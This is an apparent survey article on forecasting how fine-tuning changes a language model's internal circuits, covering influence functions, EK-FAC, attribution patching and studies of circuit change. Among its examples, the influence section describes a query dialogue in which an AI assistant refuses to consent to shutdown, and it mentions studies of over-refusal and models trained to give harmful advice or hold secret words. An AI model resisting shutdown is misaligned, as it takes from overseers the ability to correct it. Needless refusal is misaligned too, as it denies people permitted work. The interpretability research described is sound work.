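# Predicting which internal mechanisms a fine-tuning dataset will strengthen

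## What a forecast of internal change must predict

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the text before it. Developers first pretrain it on a very large body of general text, then fine-tune it by continuing the training on a much smaller dataset, chosen to give the model a skill, a manner or a set of preferences. Fine-tuning changes the model's outputs by changing its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine how it computes. As the weights change, some parts of the network start to affect the output more, others affect it less, and a few take on a different role.

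Mechanistic interpretability researchers reverse-engineer the computations inside neural networks. They can locate some of these computations and measure what they do, but nearly always in a model that has finished training. A developer would like to know before fine-tuning whether, for example, a set of friendly customer-service transcripts will also strengthen the mechanisms that produce flattery. Training data attribution methods score how much each training example contributed to something a trained model does, which makes them an obvious candidate for predicting this. Whether they can depends on what "strengthen" means and on which version of the model is used in the calculation.

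### How fine-tuning changes the weights

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), each example z is a prompt with a desired response. The loss L(z, θ) is the negative log-probability that a model with weights θ assigns to that response. Training computes the gradient of the loss, which is its slope with respect to each weight, and moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction. The learning rate η sets the size of the step.

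To avoid updating every weight of a large model, *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) freezes the original weight matrix W₀ and trains only a correction to it, the product BA of two thin matrices. For the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, this cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of up to 10,000. B starts at zero and A at random values, so the model is unchanged when training begins. The first step changes only B, and the gradient affects the model's weights through the random matrix A. A forecast that uses the gradient with respect to the full weights therefore describes a somewhat different update from the one a low-rank adapter makes.

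In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) trained on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected. Each update raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. Pairs that the model currently orders wrongly, relative to a frozen reference copy, get more weight. At the first step the model is usually identical to the reference copy, so every pair gets a weight of one half. The weights begin to differ only as training changes the model, so a forecast made from the untuned model misses these differences.

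### Heads, circuits, features and directions

These language models are transformers. They carry a vector, called the activation, for each token through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it. Attention heads move information between tokens. One set of matrices in a head determines which earlier tokens it reads from, and another determines what it writes. Between the attention steps, MLP blocks transform each token's vector separately. GPT-2 small, an old model that researchers still use for experiments, has 12 layers with 12 heads in each.

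A circuit is a subgraph of these components and their connections that carries out a particular task. The best-known example completes sentences such as "When Mark and Rebecca went to the garden, Mark gave flowers to". *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili, 2025) describes heads that detect that "Mark" occurs twice, heads that use that signal to steer attention away from Mark, and "name mover" heads that copy the remaining name to the output. Backup name movers do the copying if an experimenter disables the main ones. The circuit also contains induction heads, which continue repeated patterns by promoting B after A B … A.

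Heads are part of the architecture, but two other kinds of unit, sparse autoencoder features and concept directions, come from analysing activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separately trained network that represents an activation as a combination of a few active features out of many thousands, then reconstructs the activation from them. Many of the features have a recognisable topic. A concept direction is a single vector in activation space that represents a trait or concept. Researchers find it with a probe or by comparing activations with and without the concept. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) estimated a direction for relying on the supplied text in a starting model, and found that subtracting it suppressed the gains from SFT and DPO.

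### Measuring what a component causes

To find out whether a component matters for an output, researchers intervene on it. In activation patching they run the model on one prompt, swap in the activation that the component had on a contrasting prompt, and record how a score changes, for instance the gap between the model's scores for the right and the wrong name. Write a for the original activation, a + δ for the replacement and M for the score. The causal effect is

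Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a).

This takes a separate run for every component and every prompt. Attribution patching replaces the runs with a straight-line estimate from the gradient,

Δ ≈ ∇M(a) · δ,

and needs only two forward passes and one backward pass, as *AtP* (2024) notes, to score all components on a pair of prompts. (The word "attribution" here concerns components. Training data attribution concerns examples.)

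Attribution patching gives only a rough estimate of a component's effect. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), estimated and measured effects correlated weakly, with an R² of 0.27. In *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026), Zhang and Wang traced most of the error to the rest of the network, which responds nonlinearly to the patch, while the estimate assumes a linear response. The errors are also uneven. In a GPT-2 example from *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026), four components accounted for 80% of the total error. A forecaster can thus predict a head's attribution-patching score perfectly and still be wrong about the head's effect, and so has to check at least the most important components with real patching.

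### Three meanings of "strengthen"

People say that fine-tuning "strengthens" a component when the component becomes more active, when it gains more causal effect on the output, or when it becomes part of a circuit it was not part of before.

An SAE feature's activity and its contribution to the output can change independently. Let z be the feature's activation and s be how much the output changes per unit of z. Switching the feature off then removes roughly z × s from the output. Suppose that before fine-tuning z = 2 and s = 0.5, so the contribution is 1. If fine-tuning raises z to 4 but later layers respond less to the feature, so that s falls to 0.1, activity doubles while the contribution drops to 0.4. If z instead stays at 2 and s rises to 1, the contribution doubles with no change in activity.

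Whether a component counts as recruited also depends on a cutoff. If an analyst includes components in the circuit when their effect exceeds 1.5, one that rises from 1 to 2 is recruited, while one that rises from 5 to 9 is not, because it was already in the circuit. If the cutoff is by rank, a component can enter the circuit without changing because another fell out.

Real models show the same separations. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, ranked SAE features by how closely their activity tracked the answer to prompts such as "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Switching off the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while switching off the 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. They picked that example after the fact as an illustration, but activity also predicted effects poorly in their wider tests. Across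 four pairs of models and autoencoders, predictions from activity alone got the direction of a feature's effect right in 17–35% of cases, compared with 91–97% for gradient estimates.

*Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (Li, Sen and colleagues, 2026) compares how much each layer's attention patterns changed during fine-tuning with the layer's causal importance afterwards. It covers four models and six datasets for sentiment, question answering and translation, and finds only a weak relation. Because the comparison uses importance after fine-tuning, it doesn't show how importance itself changed. The result still rules out using the size of an internal change as a stand-in for causal role.

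Fine-tuning can also recruit heads into new roles. When Chhabra and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small on the name task, one backup head became a regular name mover, and its direct contribution to the correct name rose from 0.4 to 1.8. But fine-tuning can also improve performance with almost the same set of heads as before, as it did in the context-grounding experiments.

### Influence functions for a general measured quantity

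A forecast has to predict a number, m(θ), which can be any quantity that is computable from the weights θ and varies smoothly with them, such as the mean activation of a feature on a fixed set of prompts, the projection of activations onto a concept direction, or a head's patching effect. Recruitment has no useful slope because it is a jump across a cutoff, so a forecaster has to predict the underlying effect and then apply the cutoff.

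The influence function estimates how m would respond if one training example counted for slightly more. The derivation is short, and Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, give it in this general form. Take a dataset of N examples and add a little extra weight ε to one of them, z. Training to the minimum of the loss now gives weights

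θ(ε) = the θ that minimises (1/N) Σ L(zᵢ, θ) + ε L(z, θ).

With ε = 0 these are the ordinary trained weights, θ₁. At a minimum the total gradient is zero, whatever the value of ε:

(1/N) Σ ∇L(zᵢ, θ(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0.

Differentiate this with respect to ε and set ε = 0. The first term yields the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, times the rate at which the weights move. The second yields the gradient of the loss on z:

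H · dθ/dε + ∇L(z, θ₁) = 0, and so dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ₁).

The chain rule carries the movement of the weights over to m:

I(z) = dm/dε = −∇m(θ₁)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ₁).

From here on, a positive I(z) means that increasing the weight on z raises m. Removing z corresponds to ε = −1/N, so the estimated leave-one-out effect is −I(z)/N. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) scores removal and therefore drops the minus sign.

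The inverse Hessian accounts for the curvature of the loss. One example can move the weights further where the loss is flat than where it curves steeply, because a steep curve means that moving them would sharply raise the loss on the other examples. No one can invert the Hessian exactly for a large model, so researchers use approximations such as EK-FAC. The derivation also assumes a true minimum with positive curvature in every direction, but Sindlinger and colleagues point out that neural networks usually meet neither condition.

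### From attribution to forecast

Every term in the formula is evaluated at θ₁, the weights after fine-tuning. This suits attribution, where the tuned model already exists and the task is to find the data that shaped it, but a forecaster has only θ₀, the weights before fine-tuning.

At an exact minimum of the training loss, the gradients of all the training examples sum to zero, and so do their influences on m. Even a perfect influence calculation on the finished model therefore assigns the dataset a total effect of zero. It can rank the examples against one another, but it does not estimate how far the dataset moved m from its starting value, which is what a forecast must predict.

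A forecast has to start from θ₀ and follow the training forward. Write g for the mean loss gradient of the dataset at θ₀. One step of training moves the weights by −ηg, and to first order m changes by

m(θ₀ − ηg) − m(θ₀) ≈ −η ∇m(θ₀) · g.

The predicted change in m is positive if the direction that lowers the loss also raises m. When m is the log-probability of an answer to a different prompt, the prediction becomes the "learning dynamics" formula that *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses to study over-refusal. The formula's error grows as the square of the learning rate. The estimate is good for one small step, but fine-tuning takes hundreds or thousands of steps, and the gradients change along the way. A method that adds up the contribution of every step needs checkpoints that do not exist before training.

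One can account for curvature at θ₀ by computing −∇m(θ₀)ᵀ H⁻¹ g, where H is now the Hessian of the fine-tuning loss at the untuned weights. This expression resembles the influence function, but it predicts how m would change if the weights moved from θ₀ to the minimum of a quadratic approximation of the loss around θ₀.

We can see why the choice matters in a model with two weights. Let ∇m = (1, 0.5). The mean loss gradient is (−2, 0) for dataset A and (0, −2) for dataset B. Both datasets have the Hessian diag(4, 0.5), so the loss curves sharply in the first direction and only slightly in the second. The calculation that ignores curvature uses η = 1.

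| | Dataset A | Dataset B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean loss gradient g | (−2, 0) | (0, −2) |
| Predicted gain in m, curvature ignored: −∇m · g | 2 | 1 |
| Shift in the weights with curvature: −H⁻¹g | (0.5, 0) | (0, 4) |
| Predicted gain in m, with curvature | 0.5 | 2 |

The ranking reverses because dataset B moves the weights farther. Dataset A moves them along the direction to which m is more sensitive, but the loss there soon starts to rise, so the weights stop after half a unit. Dataset B moves them four units along a direction to which m is half as sensitive.

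Either row of predictions can be right, depending on how long training lasts. If both losses are exactly quadratic and gradient descent runs with a learning rate of 0.01, dataset A produces the larger gain in m for the first 48 steps, and dataset B overtakes it on the 49th. A forecast of which dataset strengthens the mechanism more is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the length of training.

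Recruitment, in which training brings an idle head into use, is harder to forecast. Let m be a head's attribution-patching score, the product of an activation difference δ and a sensitivity s. By the product rule, the gradient of m is s∇δ + δ∇s. Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026) base their forecasts on this gradient in *Beyond Static Interpretability*. If a head is idle in the untuned model, with δ and s both near zero, both terms are near zero and the first-order forecast is almost no change for every possible dataset. Yet training may raise both factors, and therefore the score, to 1. Chen and colleagues call this a chicken-and-egg dilemma, because on a new task the circuit to be located emerges only once the model has learned the task. Grosse and colleagues likewise expected influence functions to miss the formation of complex circuits, because the estimates hold only near the weights used to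 compute them.

### What counts as a successful forecast

A researcher can explain an internal change after training by pointing to examples with high influence scores, find data whose removal alters the change (which takes a second training run to confirm), or forecast the change before training. Success at one of these tasks does not imply success at the next. If a dataset contains two copies of the example that drives a change, the pair fully explains the change, but removing only one copy may have no effect. A successful removal experiment does not show that the change could have been forecast, because the experiment starts from scores computed on the finished model.

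Most of the existing evidence is retrospective. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for safety, makes this point about early-warning signals in general and argues that they need prospective validation before anyone relies on them. The cases that follow are therefore held to a prospective test. The forecaster fixes the quantity m, the prompts and the prediction before training, using only the dataset and the untuned model. Someone then trains the model, measures m on the same prompts, with an intervention if the claim is about causal effect, and compares the forecast with simple baselines.

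A forecast that looks impressive may do no better than the simplest baseline, which is to assume that nothing changes. In the context-grounding experiments, a 7-billion-parameter model had 784 attention heads, and seven of the eight most important were the same after DPO as before. A forecaster who repeated the old list would have gotten seven of the eight right without looking at the dataset, whereas random guessing would have averaged fewer than 0.1 correct heads.

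Another baseline predicts the same change for every dataset. Li and colleagues found the largest shifts in representation in roughly the last tenth of the layers, for all their models and tasks, so "the late layers will change most" would have been a correct forecast without any information about the data. A third baseline uses simple counts. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) predicts misbehaviour rather than mechanisms, and its signals include how often the failure occurs in the training data and how often the model already showed it. Gradients and Hessians are worth computing only where they predict better than baselines like these. To show that they do, a study has to tune the same model on several datasets that change m by different amounts.

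## What happens to circuits during fine-tuning

A natural first forecast is that fine-tuning will strengthen whatever mechanism the model already uses for a task. Several research groups have compared circuits before and after fine-tuning. Their measurements show how often this forecast is right, and any other forecast would have to match them too.

### One circuit in four models

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) studies how the language model Llama-7B keeps track of objects. Each prompt places seven objects in seven labelled boxes and ends with an unfinished sentence such as "Box F contains the". Llama-7B reaches 66% accuracy, while guessing among the seven objects would give 14%. The paper compares it with three fine-tuned versions. Vicuna-7B was trained on user conversations, Goat-7B on synthetic arithmetic with LoRA, and FLoat-7B on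 the same arithmetic without LoRA.

They located the responsible attention heads by path patching, which narrows activation patching to a single route through the network. They ran the model on a prompt, then replaced the signal going from one head directly to the output with the signal from a scrambled prompt, which had other objects, labels and question. The head's score was the proportional change in the probability of the right object,

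(p_patched − p_original) / p_original,

so the most negative scores marked the most important heads. Having found the heads that write the answer, the researchers looked for the heads that feed them, and continued backwards through the network.

Dropping heads that contributed less than 1% left 72, in four groups. Five "structure readers" act at the first mention of the queried box and collect information from that part of the list. Twenty "position detectors" act at the box's label in the question and use that information to compute the right object's position in the list. Seven "position transmitters" carry the position to the last token, where 40 "value fetchers" use it to attend to the object and copy it into the answer.

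The researchers found evidence that the position heads carry the box's position by inserting the heads' activations from a prompt about the third box into a prompt about the first. The model then tended to name the object in the third box.

To see whether the tuned models use the same circuit, the researchers ran each model with every head outside the circuit fixed at its average output. They also extracted a circuit from Goat-7B and ran it alone in all four models.

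| Model | Fine-tuning data | Accuracy, whole model | Llama-7B's circuit alone | Goat-7B's circuit alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | none | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| Vicuna-7B | conversations | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| Goat-7B | arithmetic, LoRA | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| FLoat-7B | arithmetic, all weights | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.79 |

Random sets of 72 heads scored close to zero, so these 72 heads do perform the task in all four models. They also got better at it, scoring 0.66 on their own in Llama-7B and 0.73 in Goat-7B. That increase is a little under half of the total gain from arithmetic training, and the rest depends on other heads.

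The last column shows that Goat-7B's circuit alone scores 0.77 in the untuned Llama-7B, well above the whole model's 0.66. Silencing the heads outside that circuit, with no training, gives about two-thirds of the improvement from fine-tuning. Prakash and colleagues suspect that some of the silenced heads interfere with the right answer. Fine-tuning may have helped partly by reducing this interference, and a forecaster who tracked only the useful heads would miss that effect.

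Goat-7B's circuit has 175 heads, including 54 of the 72 in Llama-7B's circuit. The researchers began pruning from 200 candidate heads in Goat-7B but only 90 in Llama-7B, so some of the 121 additional heads may reflect the longer starting list rather than a change made by fine-tuning.

One experiment tested which step had improved by running Llama-7B and Goat-7B on the same prompt and copying the output of one group of heads from Goat-7B into Llama-7B. Copying the value fetchers' output alone brought Llama-7B up to Goat-7B's accuracy, and copying the position transmitters' output gave a smaller boost. FLoat-7B's heads had similar effects. Copying outputs between models could work only because the models still encode the information in much the same way.

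### The name circuit over 100 epochs

Chhabra and colleagues tracked the name-completion circuit of GPT-2 small through much longer training, on 6,360 prompts of the task itself. The gap between the model's scores for the right name and the repeated one rose from 3.55 before fine-tuning to 6.32 after one pass through the data, 11.56 after three and 26.83 after 100.

The circuit grew over the same period from 1.92% to 2.68% of the network, but the new heads contributed only about 2.2 of the circuit's 11.5 points after three passes and 0.4 of 26.7 after 100. Someone who predicted that the original heads would get stronger would have been almost entirely right.

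Even after 100 passes, training had also strengthened the original circuit's "negative name movers", heads that lower the score of the right name. This is odd because one might expect training to weaken whatever opposes the right answer.

The researchers also examined versions of GPT-2 fine-tuned on general data. They found much the same circuit in each, but the amount of strengthening varied. The gap was 5.39 after instruction data, 4.5 after mathematics papers and 3.46 after Wikipedia text, which was slightly below its value before fine-tuning.

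### Tasks the model starts out failing

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* that GPT-2 gets about 98% of the name prompts right before any fine-tuning. They doubted that findings from such tasks apply to ordinary fine-tuning, where the model starts out weak, so they chose mathematical exercises that Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, mostly gets wrong. Full fine-tuning raised its accuracy from 15.7% to 91.5% on continuing number sequences, from 18.8% to 91.4% on least common multiples, and from 9.9% to 63.6% on sums with numbers up to 500. LoRA did about as well at its largest setting.

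For the circuit analysis they used LoRA, saved the model at ten points during training, and extracted a circuit from each as well as from the untuned model. Their method scores every connection, or edge, between components. It is a version of attribution patching that averages the gradient over several points between the normal activation and the altered one:

score = | (e_altered − e_normal) · (1/m) Σ ∇L(eₖ) |

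Here e is the activation that passes along the edge, L is the loss, and e₁ to eₘ are the points in between. The researchers used m = 5 and kept the top 5% of edges. The resulting circuits, run alone, reproduced more than 70% of the model's performance on every task, and usually more than 80%, both before and after fine-tuning. But a circuit that faithfully reproduces a model with 10% accuracy mostly produces wrong answers, so the starting circuit does not yet solve the task.

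They then counted how many nodes (attention heads and MLP blocks) and how many edges entered or left the circuit between one checkpoint and the next. The change rate averages these counts over the n intervals and divides by S₀, the number of nodes or edges in the starting circuit:

change rate = (1/n) Σ (changes from t to t + 1) / S₀ × 100%

During fine-tuning, the circuit's edges changed two to three times as much as its nodes. New nodes appeared mostly in the middle and later layers, edge changes were concentrated in the middle layers, and the early layers hardly changed. The circuit changed less as accuracy levelled off. Two larger models, GPT-Neo-2.7B and OPT-6.7B, showed the same pattern, and OPT-6.7B had the highest change rates.

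Wang and colleagues contrast this result with the two earlier studies, in which circuits mainly gained components, but the findings disagree less than that suggests. The nodes in Wang and colleagues' circuits stayed largely the same, and Prakash and colleagues would not have seen individual edges being swapped because they compared sets of heads. Part of the difference between edge and node changes also comes from how they are counted. A node presumably stays in the circuit as long as one of its edges does, so a head can lose half its connections without being counted as changed. An edge near the rank cutoff can also drop out and return, adding to the total number of edge changes each time.

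Still, the rewiring seems to matter for learning. The researchers picked the five layers whose edges had changed most and gave them larger LoRA matrices in a new training run. On number sequences this reached 92.2%, against 81.7% when they picked five layers at random. They needed a finished fine-tuning run to identify those layers, so the method does not predict which layers will change.

A further experiment came closer to a prediction. For two-step problems such as (43 − 7) × 21, the layers were chosen from the combined circuits for addition/subtraction and multiplication/division, without using a circuit for the two-step task. Accuracy was 65.5%, compared with 62.3% for random layers and 67.2% for layers chosen from the two-step circuit. Circuits from related tasks gave a fair idea of where the new task would need capacity.

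### Tuning only the parts that matter now

If a model's circuit before fine-tuning were a good guide to its circuit afterward, a developer could locate the important parts and tune only those. Methods for removing knowledge from models often work this way. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, tested the idea on Mistral-7B. They trained it on arithmetic while trying to preserve its performance on a set of science questions. In one run they tuned only the 800 weight matrices (about a fifth of the total) that looked most important in the untuned model. In another they tuned 800 chosen at random, with the same mix of attention and MLP matrices.

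Both runs beat full fine-tuning, but the located matrices did no better than the random ones. When the researchers varied the number from 500 to 4,000, arithmetic accuracy stayed between 0.71 and 0.76 for located matrices and between 0.72 and 0.75 for random ones.

This alone does not show that the circuit had moved, because training any fifth of the network might be enough to learn arithmetic. To check, the researchers fine-tuned the whole model, located the important parts in the tuned model, then went back to the untuned model and trained only those parts. This did better on both arithmetic and the science questions, so the choice of parts matters, and the untuned model was a poor guide to it. They report this comparison only for arithmetic, so it is unclear how general the result is. In *Beyond Static Interpretability*, Chen and colleagues try to estimate the tuned circuit before fine-tuning.

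*Navigating by Old Maps* also measures the movement directly. The authors patch each edge to find its causal effect I, before and after training, and add up the differences:

circuit distance = Σ | I_after − I_before |

This distance avoids the cutoff problem, since an edge that barely changes adds little to the total. In most tests, the attention parts moved more than the MLP parts. On two factual-recall datasets, the distances were 1.15 and 1.20 for attention and 0.46 and 0.41 for MLPs (in units of 10⁻⁵). A pronoun task was an exception, with 0.89 for attention and 0.95 for MLPs. Dataset size hardly mattered. Going from 500 to 100,000 examples of the name task changed the attention distance from 1.57 to 1.50.

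The researchers use the difference between attention and MLPs to explain why locating the parts to tune in advance appears to work for removing factual knowledge, which depends heavily on MLPs. Their own evidence for this is thin. When they removed biological knowledge from the model, tuning the located parts scored 0.736 for forgetting, compared with 0.716 for random parts. For the skill of continuing repeated patterns, the scores were 0.955 and 0.952.

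Results on the pronoun task are encouraging for gradient-based forecasts. Parts located by edge attribution patching gave an accuracy of 0.91 after tuning, compared with 0.88 and 0.84 for two other circuit-search methods. The three methods performed about equally well on arithmetic. Chen and colleagues suggest that gradients in the untuned model already contain some information about where training will go, which makes sense because training follows gradients.

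### Traces on unrelated text

Fine-tuning also changes activations on text unrelated to the training data. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) examined 33 models that other researchers might use as test subjects. Twenty had learned a set of false facts, six gave harmful advice, six played a game with a secret word, and one had learned a preference for cats from number sequences.

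The researchers ran each fine-tuned model and its original on 10,000 random samples of web text, and averaged the difference between their middle-layer activations at each of the first five tokens. They then translated these averages into words. For a model fine-tuned on false claims about baking, the words included "Culinary". Across the models, 20–80% of the top 20 words were relevant to the training topic at the position with the most relevant words. Adding the difference to a model's activations as it generated text made the output resemble the fine-tuning data.

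An AI agent that had information from the activation differences, but did not know the training topic, identified the broad topic for 91% of the models after at most five exchanges with them. An agent without the activation differences identified it for 39%, even with 50 exchanges.

Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training example is about baking, the model can lower its loss by representing baking all the time. To test this, they replaced the tuned activations along the trace's direction with the original ones. Loss on the fine-tuning data rose in all three models they tested, while loss on general text fell in two.

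Mixing in unrelated text weakened the trace. One piece of web text for every ten fine-tuning examples made a clear difference, and with equal amounts the agents could not reliably identify the topics. The mixing also made the models learn the false facts less well, most noticeably in Llama 3.2 1B.

The effect of mixing ordinary web text into the fine-tuning data is hard to predict from the first training step. A model already fits such text fairly well, so the average gradient on it should be small at the start, and adding a little of it hardly changes the predicted first step. The text has its effect later, when fine-tuning starts to distort how the model processes it and the loss on it rises. An estimate that includes curvature could in principle capture this later effect, which a simple sum of first-step effects would miss.

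The trace also limits what researchers can learn from narrow datasets, which they like because they know what the model should have learned. Broad chat tuning left little or no trace, so a forecasting method that correctly predicts a shift towards baking after training on 40,000 documents about cakes may be of little use on an ordinary mixed dataset.

### When to bet on existing mechanisms

Predicting that fine-tuning will strengthen existing mechanisms is a good default when the model already performs the task reasonably well and the forecast only has to name the heads involved. This prediction held for box tracking, name completion and context grounding. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) likewise describes post-training as tuning a cue-routing mechanism that pretraining had already produced. In such cases, fine-tuning mainly elicits an existing ability.

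The default prediction is less accurate when the model starts out worse at the task. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, attention circuits changed by 0.89 to 1.12 on tasks where Mistral-7B began above 70% accuracy, and by 1.35 to 1.89 where it began below 40%. They changed by 0.80 to 1.06 even on examples the model already answered perfectly. Some of this last change may be measurement noise, because edge rankings from two random samples of the same data correlated at only 0.80 to 0.85.

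It may also fail when training changes the kind of prediction the model makes. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) concerns models that go from predicting the next token to filling in masked ones, and its title suggests that their mechanisms change.

Even where the default picks the right heads, it can get the direction of change wrong. Chhabra and colleagues made three corrupted versions of the name dataset, each of which alters one word in the second clause of the example about Mark and Rebecca, "Mark gave flowers to Rebecca":

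- With "Mark" as the last word, the gap between the right and the repeated name fell from 3.55 to −11.06 in five passes. The name movers began to copy the repeated name, and the negative name movers switched to suppressing it.
- With a random name such as "Stephanie" as the last word, the name movers lost their ability to copy the right name.
- With a random name in place of "Mark" at the start of the clause, the researchers found no significant change in the circuit.

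In the first two cases, the damage was mostly confined to the original circuit, and retraining on the correct sentences restored that circuit. Someone who knew only the untuned model could have listed the heads at risk, but would have needed the dataset to predict whether those heads would strengthen, reverse or stay the same.

The default prediction also doesn't indicate how much a given dataset will help. It is the same for Vicuna-7B's conversations and Goat-7B's arithmetic, but box-tracking accuracy rose by one percentage point after fine-tuning on the conversations and by 16 after fine-tuning on the arithmetic. Topic similarity would not have predicted this difference either, because arithmetic is not obviously closer to box tracking than conversation is.

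## Influence functions and their approximations on large language models

To predict that fine-tuning on arithmetic will improve box tracking more than fine-tuning on conversations, a forecaster has to work out how each dataset would move the weights. The influence function does this for single examples, but its formula contains the inverse of the Hessian H. For a model with 52 billion weights, H has about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, far too many to store.

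The formula only needs the inverse multiplied by a vector, though. A researcher can compute ∇mᵀ H⁻¹, the computationally intensive step, once per measured quantity and then take its dot product with the gradient of each training example.

Earlier work computed this product with iterative methods such as LiSSA, which starts from ∇m and corrects it repeatedly. As Grosse and colleagues note, each correction takes at least as much computation as a gradient, accurate results often take thousands of corrections, and the procedure starts again for every new quantity. This makes it impractical for forecasting changes in ten thousand SAE features. EK-FAC does most of the computation in advance and reuses it for every quantity.

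### An invertible measure of curvature

In a real network the loss is flat in some directions and curves downward in others, so the Hessian may have no inverse, or one that points the wrong way. Researchers therefore replace it with the Gauss-Newton Hessian,

G = E[Jᵀ H_out J].

J contains the slopes of the network's output scores with respect to its weights, and H_out is the curvature of the loss with respect to those scores. G includes the curvature of the loss function but omits the curvature of the network itself. Because the cross-entropy loss never curves downward with respect to the output scores, G has no negative eigenvalues. Some eigenvalues can still be zero, so researchers add a small positive number λ, called the damping, to every eigenvalue.

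Damping controls how much the flat directions contribute to the influence score. The inverse multiplies a gradient by 1/curvature, so a direction with curvature 0.001 gets a factor of 1,000. With λ = 0.1 that factor drops to about 10, while the factor for a direction with curvature 10 hardly changes. If λ is much larger than all the curvatures, every direction gets roughly the same factor and the score becomes a plain dot product of two gradients.

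### EK-FAC step by step

EK-FAC ignores interactions between layers and approximates G separately for each weight matrix, which leaves one block of G per matrix. A matrix with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 16.8 million weights, so its block has about 16.8 million rows and as many columns, or about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ entries. At four bytes each, the entries would fill more than a petabyte.

The big saving comes from the form of the gradient. For one token, the gradient of the weight matrix is the product s aᵀ, where a is the vector of the layer's inputs and s is the gradient with respect to its outputs. The block's entry for the weights (i, j) and (k, l) is the average of sᵢ sₖ aⱼ aₗ. K-FAC, the older method that EK-FAC improves on, replaces this average of a product with a product of averages:

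E[sᵢ sₖ aⱼ aₗ] ≈ E[sᵢ sₖ] · E[aⱼ aₗ].

The whole block now follows from two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, S = E[s sᵀ] and A = E[a aᵀ]. Together they have about 3.4 × 10⁷ entries, some eight million times fewer than the block. In matrix notation the block is the Kronecker product A ⊗ S, and its inverse applied to a gradient V (arranged as a matrix) is S⁻¹ V A⁻¹. Two inversions of ordinary size replace one impossible one. (To get s, researchers sample the next token from the model's own predictions, because the real next token would give a different matrix.)

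K-FAC would be exact if a layer's inputs were independent of its output gradients. Suppose a layer has a single weight, with input a and output gradient s, and that a² = 4 and s² = 0 on half the tokens, while a² = 0 and s² = 4 on the other half. The true curvature is the average of a²s², which is 0, but K-FAC multiplies the average of a² by the average of s² and gets 2 × 2 = 4.

The eigenvalue correction, the "E" in EK-FAC, reduces this error. It keeps the eigenvectors of A and S, here Q_A and Q_S, as a set of axes but throws away the eigenvalues that came with them. In their place it uses the average squared gradient measured along each pair of axes:

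Λᵢⱼ = E[(Q_Sᵀ s aᵀ Q_A)²ᵢⱼ].

In the one-weight example this gives the correct answer, 0. Λ is a third 4,096 × 4,096 array, so storage rises to about 5.0 × 10⁷ numbers, three times the size of the weight matrix. Damping is now easy, because λ is just added to every entry of Λ. To apply the damped inverse to a gradient V, one rotates V onto the axes, divides entry by entry, and rotates back:

Q_S [(Q_Sᵀ V Q_A) ÷ (Λ + λ)] Q_Aᵀ.

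Grosse and colleagues set λ in each layer to a tenth of the average entry of Λ. A transformer's gradient sums over all the tokens in a sequence, but they fitted A and S as if the tokens were unrelated and used the full summed gradient only for Λ.

### Influence in models of up to 52 billion parameters

Grosse and colleagues used this approximation to compute influence for four pretrained language models with about 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. Computing the inverse was no longer the bottleneck, but they still needed a gradient for every candidate training sequence. Doing this for the whole pretraining corpus would take as much computation as pretraining, and they would have to repeat it for each query.

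One remedy was to rank the corpus by word overlap with the query, using TF-IDF, which gives rare words more weight, and score only the top 10,000 sequences. This misses cases in which the model generalises between texts that share a theme but few words. The alternative was to compute each training gradient once and use it for many queries. The researchers compressed the query vectors into rank-32 matrices with negligible error, so that hundreds fitted in memory, and scanned at least 10 million unfiltered sequences, which was still a fraction of the corpus.

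The most influential text changed with model size. One query was a dialogue in which an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down. For the smallest model, the top sequences shared little with the query beyond words such as "continue" and "existing". For the largest, they included a scene from a novel in which a spaceship's computer faces separation from its crew, and a story about a man close to death in a desert. Results from testing a dataset on a small model may therefore not hold for a large one.

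Because EK-FAC treats layers separately, each influence score is a sum of contributions from the layers. Averaged over 50 queries, these contributions were spread about evenly across the layers of the 52-billion-parameter model. For individual queries, influence was more concentrated, in the upper layers for simple facts and memorised quotations and in the middle layers for mathematics, code and translation. A layer's share measures how much of the estimated change in m comes from changes to that layer's weights, not how much the layer contributes to the output.

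These scores have a serious gap for studying circuits because Grosse and colleagues held the attention weights fixed and computed influence only through the MLP blocks. The box-tracking and name circuits consist largely of attention heads, and in *Navigating by Old Maps* the attention components usually changed more than the MLPs. EK-FAC can also handle attention matrices, and later work on how data influences single heads needs them.

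### Why the estimates do not match retraining

The obvious way to check an influence estimate is to remove the example, retrain the model and compare. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) did this for small models in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, removing 20 random examples one at a time. The estimates matched retraining for logistic regression, whose loss has a single minimum, but mostly did not for neural networks.

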